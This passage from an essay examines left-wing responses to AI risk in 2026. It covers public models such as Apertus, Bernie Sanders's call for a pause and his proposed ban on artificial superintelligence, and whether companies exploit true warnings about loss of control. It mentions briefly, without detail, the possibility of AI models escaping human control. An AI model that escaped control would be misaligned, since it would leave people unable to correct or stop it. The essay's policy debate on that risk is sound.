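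AP reported that Donald Trump and Sam Altman had also shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI's owners expect to gain more from favourable policies than they would give up in stock. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the companies and have public institutions build their own models. Swiss researchers and public servants have built one, Apertus, using properly licensed data and renewable energy. Apertus shows that a public body can follow different rules, but it isn't powerful enough to test whether such a body would be careful with a dangerous model. A public model that could compete with the best would also put another developer in the race.

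### Sanders's ban

In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause AI development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that he cited each company's own earlier statements about stopping if its systems became too dangerous to control. He was using immanent critique, judging the companies by their own statements, and as a legislator he could also propose a law.

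He did so on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, so it addresses the race between states as well as the one between companies.

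In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) gives loss of control as the reason for the ban and adds that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. The complaint about oligarchs would justify public ownership, but loss of control justifies a ban even under full public ownership.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would therefore also ban AGI, which left accelerationists would need for full automation.

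In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is a reasonable principle when a mistake could be irreversible. But a ban also has drawbacks, and Bastani would include every year that people spend in jobs a machine could have done.

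### When the warning is true and companies exploit it

People can welcome technology and still take this danger seriously. Leigh Phillips co-wrote *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), which argued that socialists could learn from how giant corporations plan. In September 2026, Phillips defended the warnings about AI, while granting that earlier hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse gave people good reason for suspicion. Phillips also lists past prophecies of doom that came to nothing, including the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers in 2000. But Y2K can also support taking warnings seriously, because programmers spent years fixing the code.

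In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman goes further and accuses liberals and the left of denying the threat of AI the way the right denied climate change. The comparison is unfair to sceptics, because climate scientists had reached a broad consensus by 2006, the year Bregman has in mind. Lovely himself wrote that permanent loss of control to machines was far from a scientific consensus.

Phillips, Lovely and Couldry all think that companies put profit before safety and that the danger is real. Damon, who thinks capital has seized on the warning, also concedes the danger. These positions are consistent, because a company can exploit a warning that is true. Evidence that it used the warning to win contracts would support the charge of exploitation but wouldn't change how likely the danger is. The company could also still be guilty if evidence that models escape control supported the warning.

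Socialists who hold both views can still find ideology in how companies describe the danger. A company that attributed the risk to the technology alone would present the effects of its own race for profit as a fact of nature. This epistemic error would protect the company by hiding one of the causes of the risk. But critics would have to find companies that say this. Amodei's September essay doesn't fit, because in it he blames the pace of competition and asks governments to help slow it.

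A better question for Amodei is why he wants to slow the race but not halt it. He could answer, as he has argued before, that a halt would leave AI to authoritarian states. Sanders's bill would make international agreement American policy, so Anthropic's response to it would be a test of that answer. If Anthropic opposed the bill even with a verified agreement that included China, fear of China could not be the reason, and profit would be a much more likely one.
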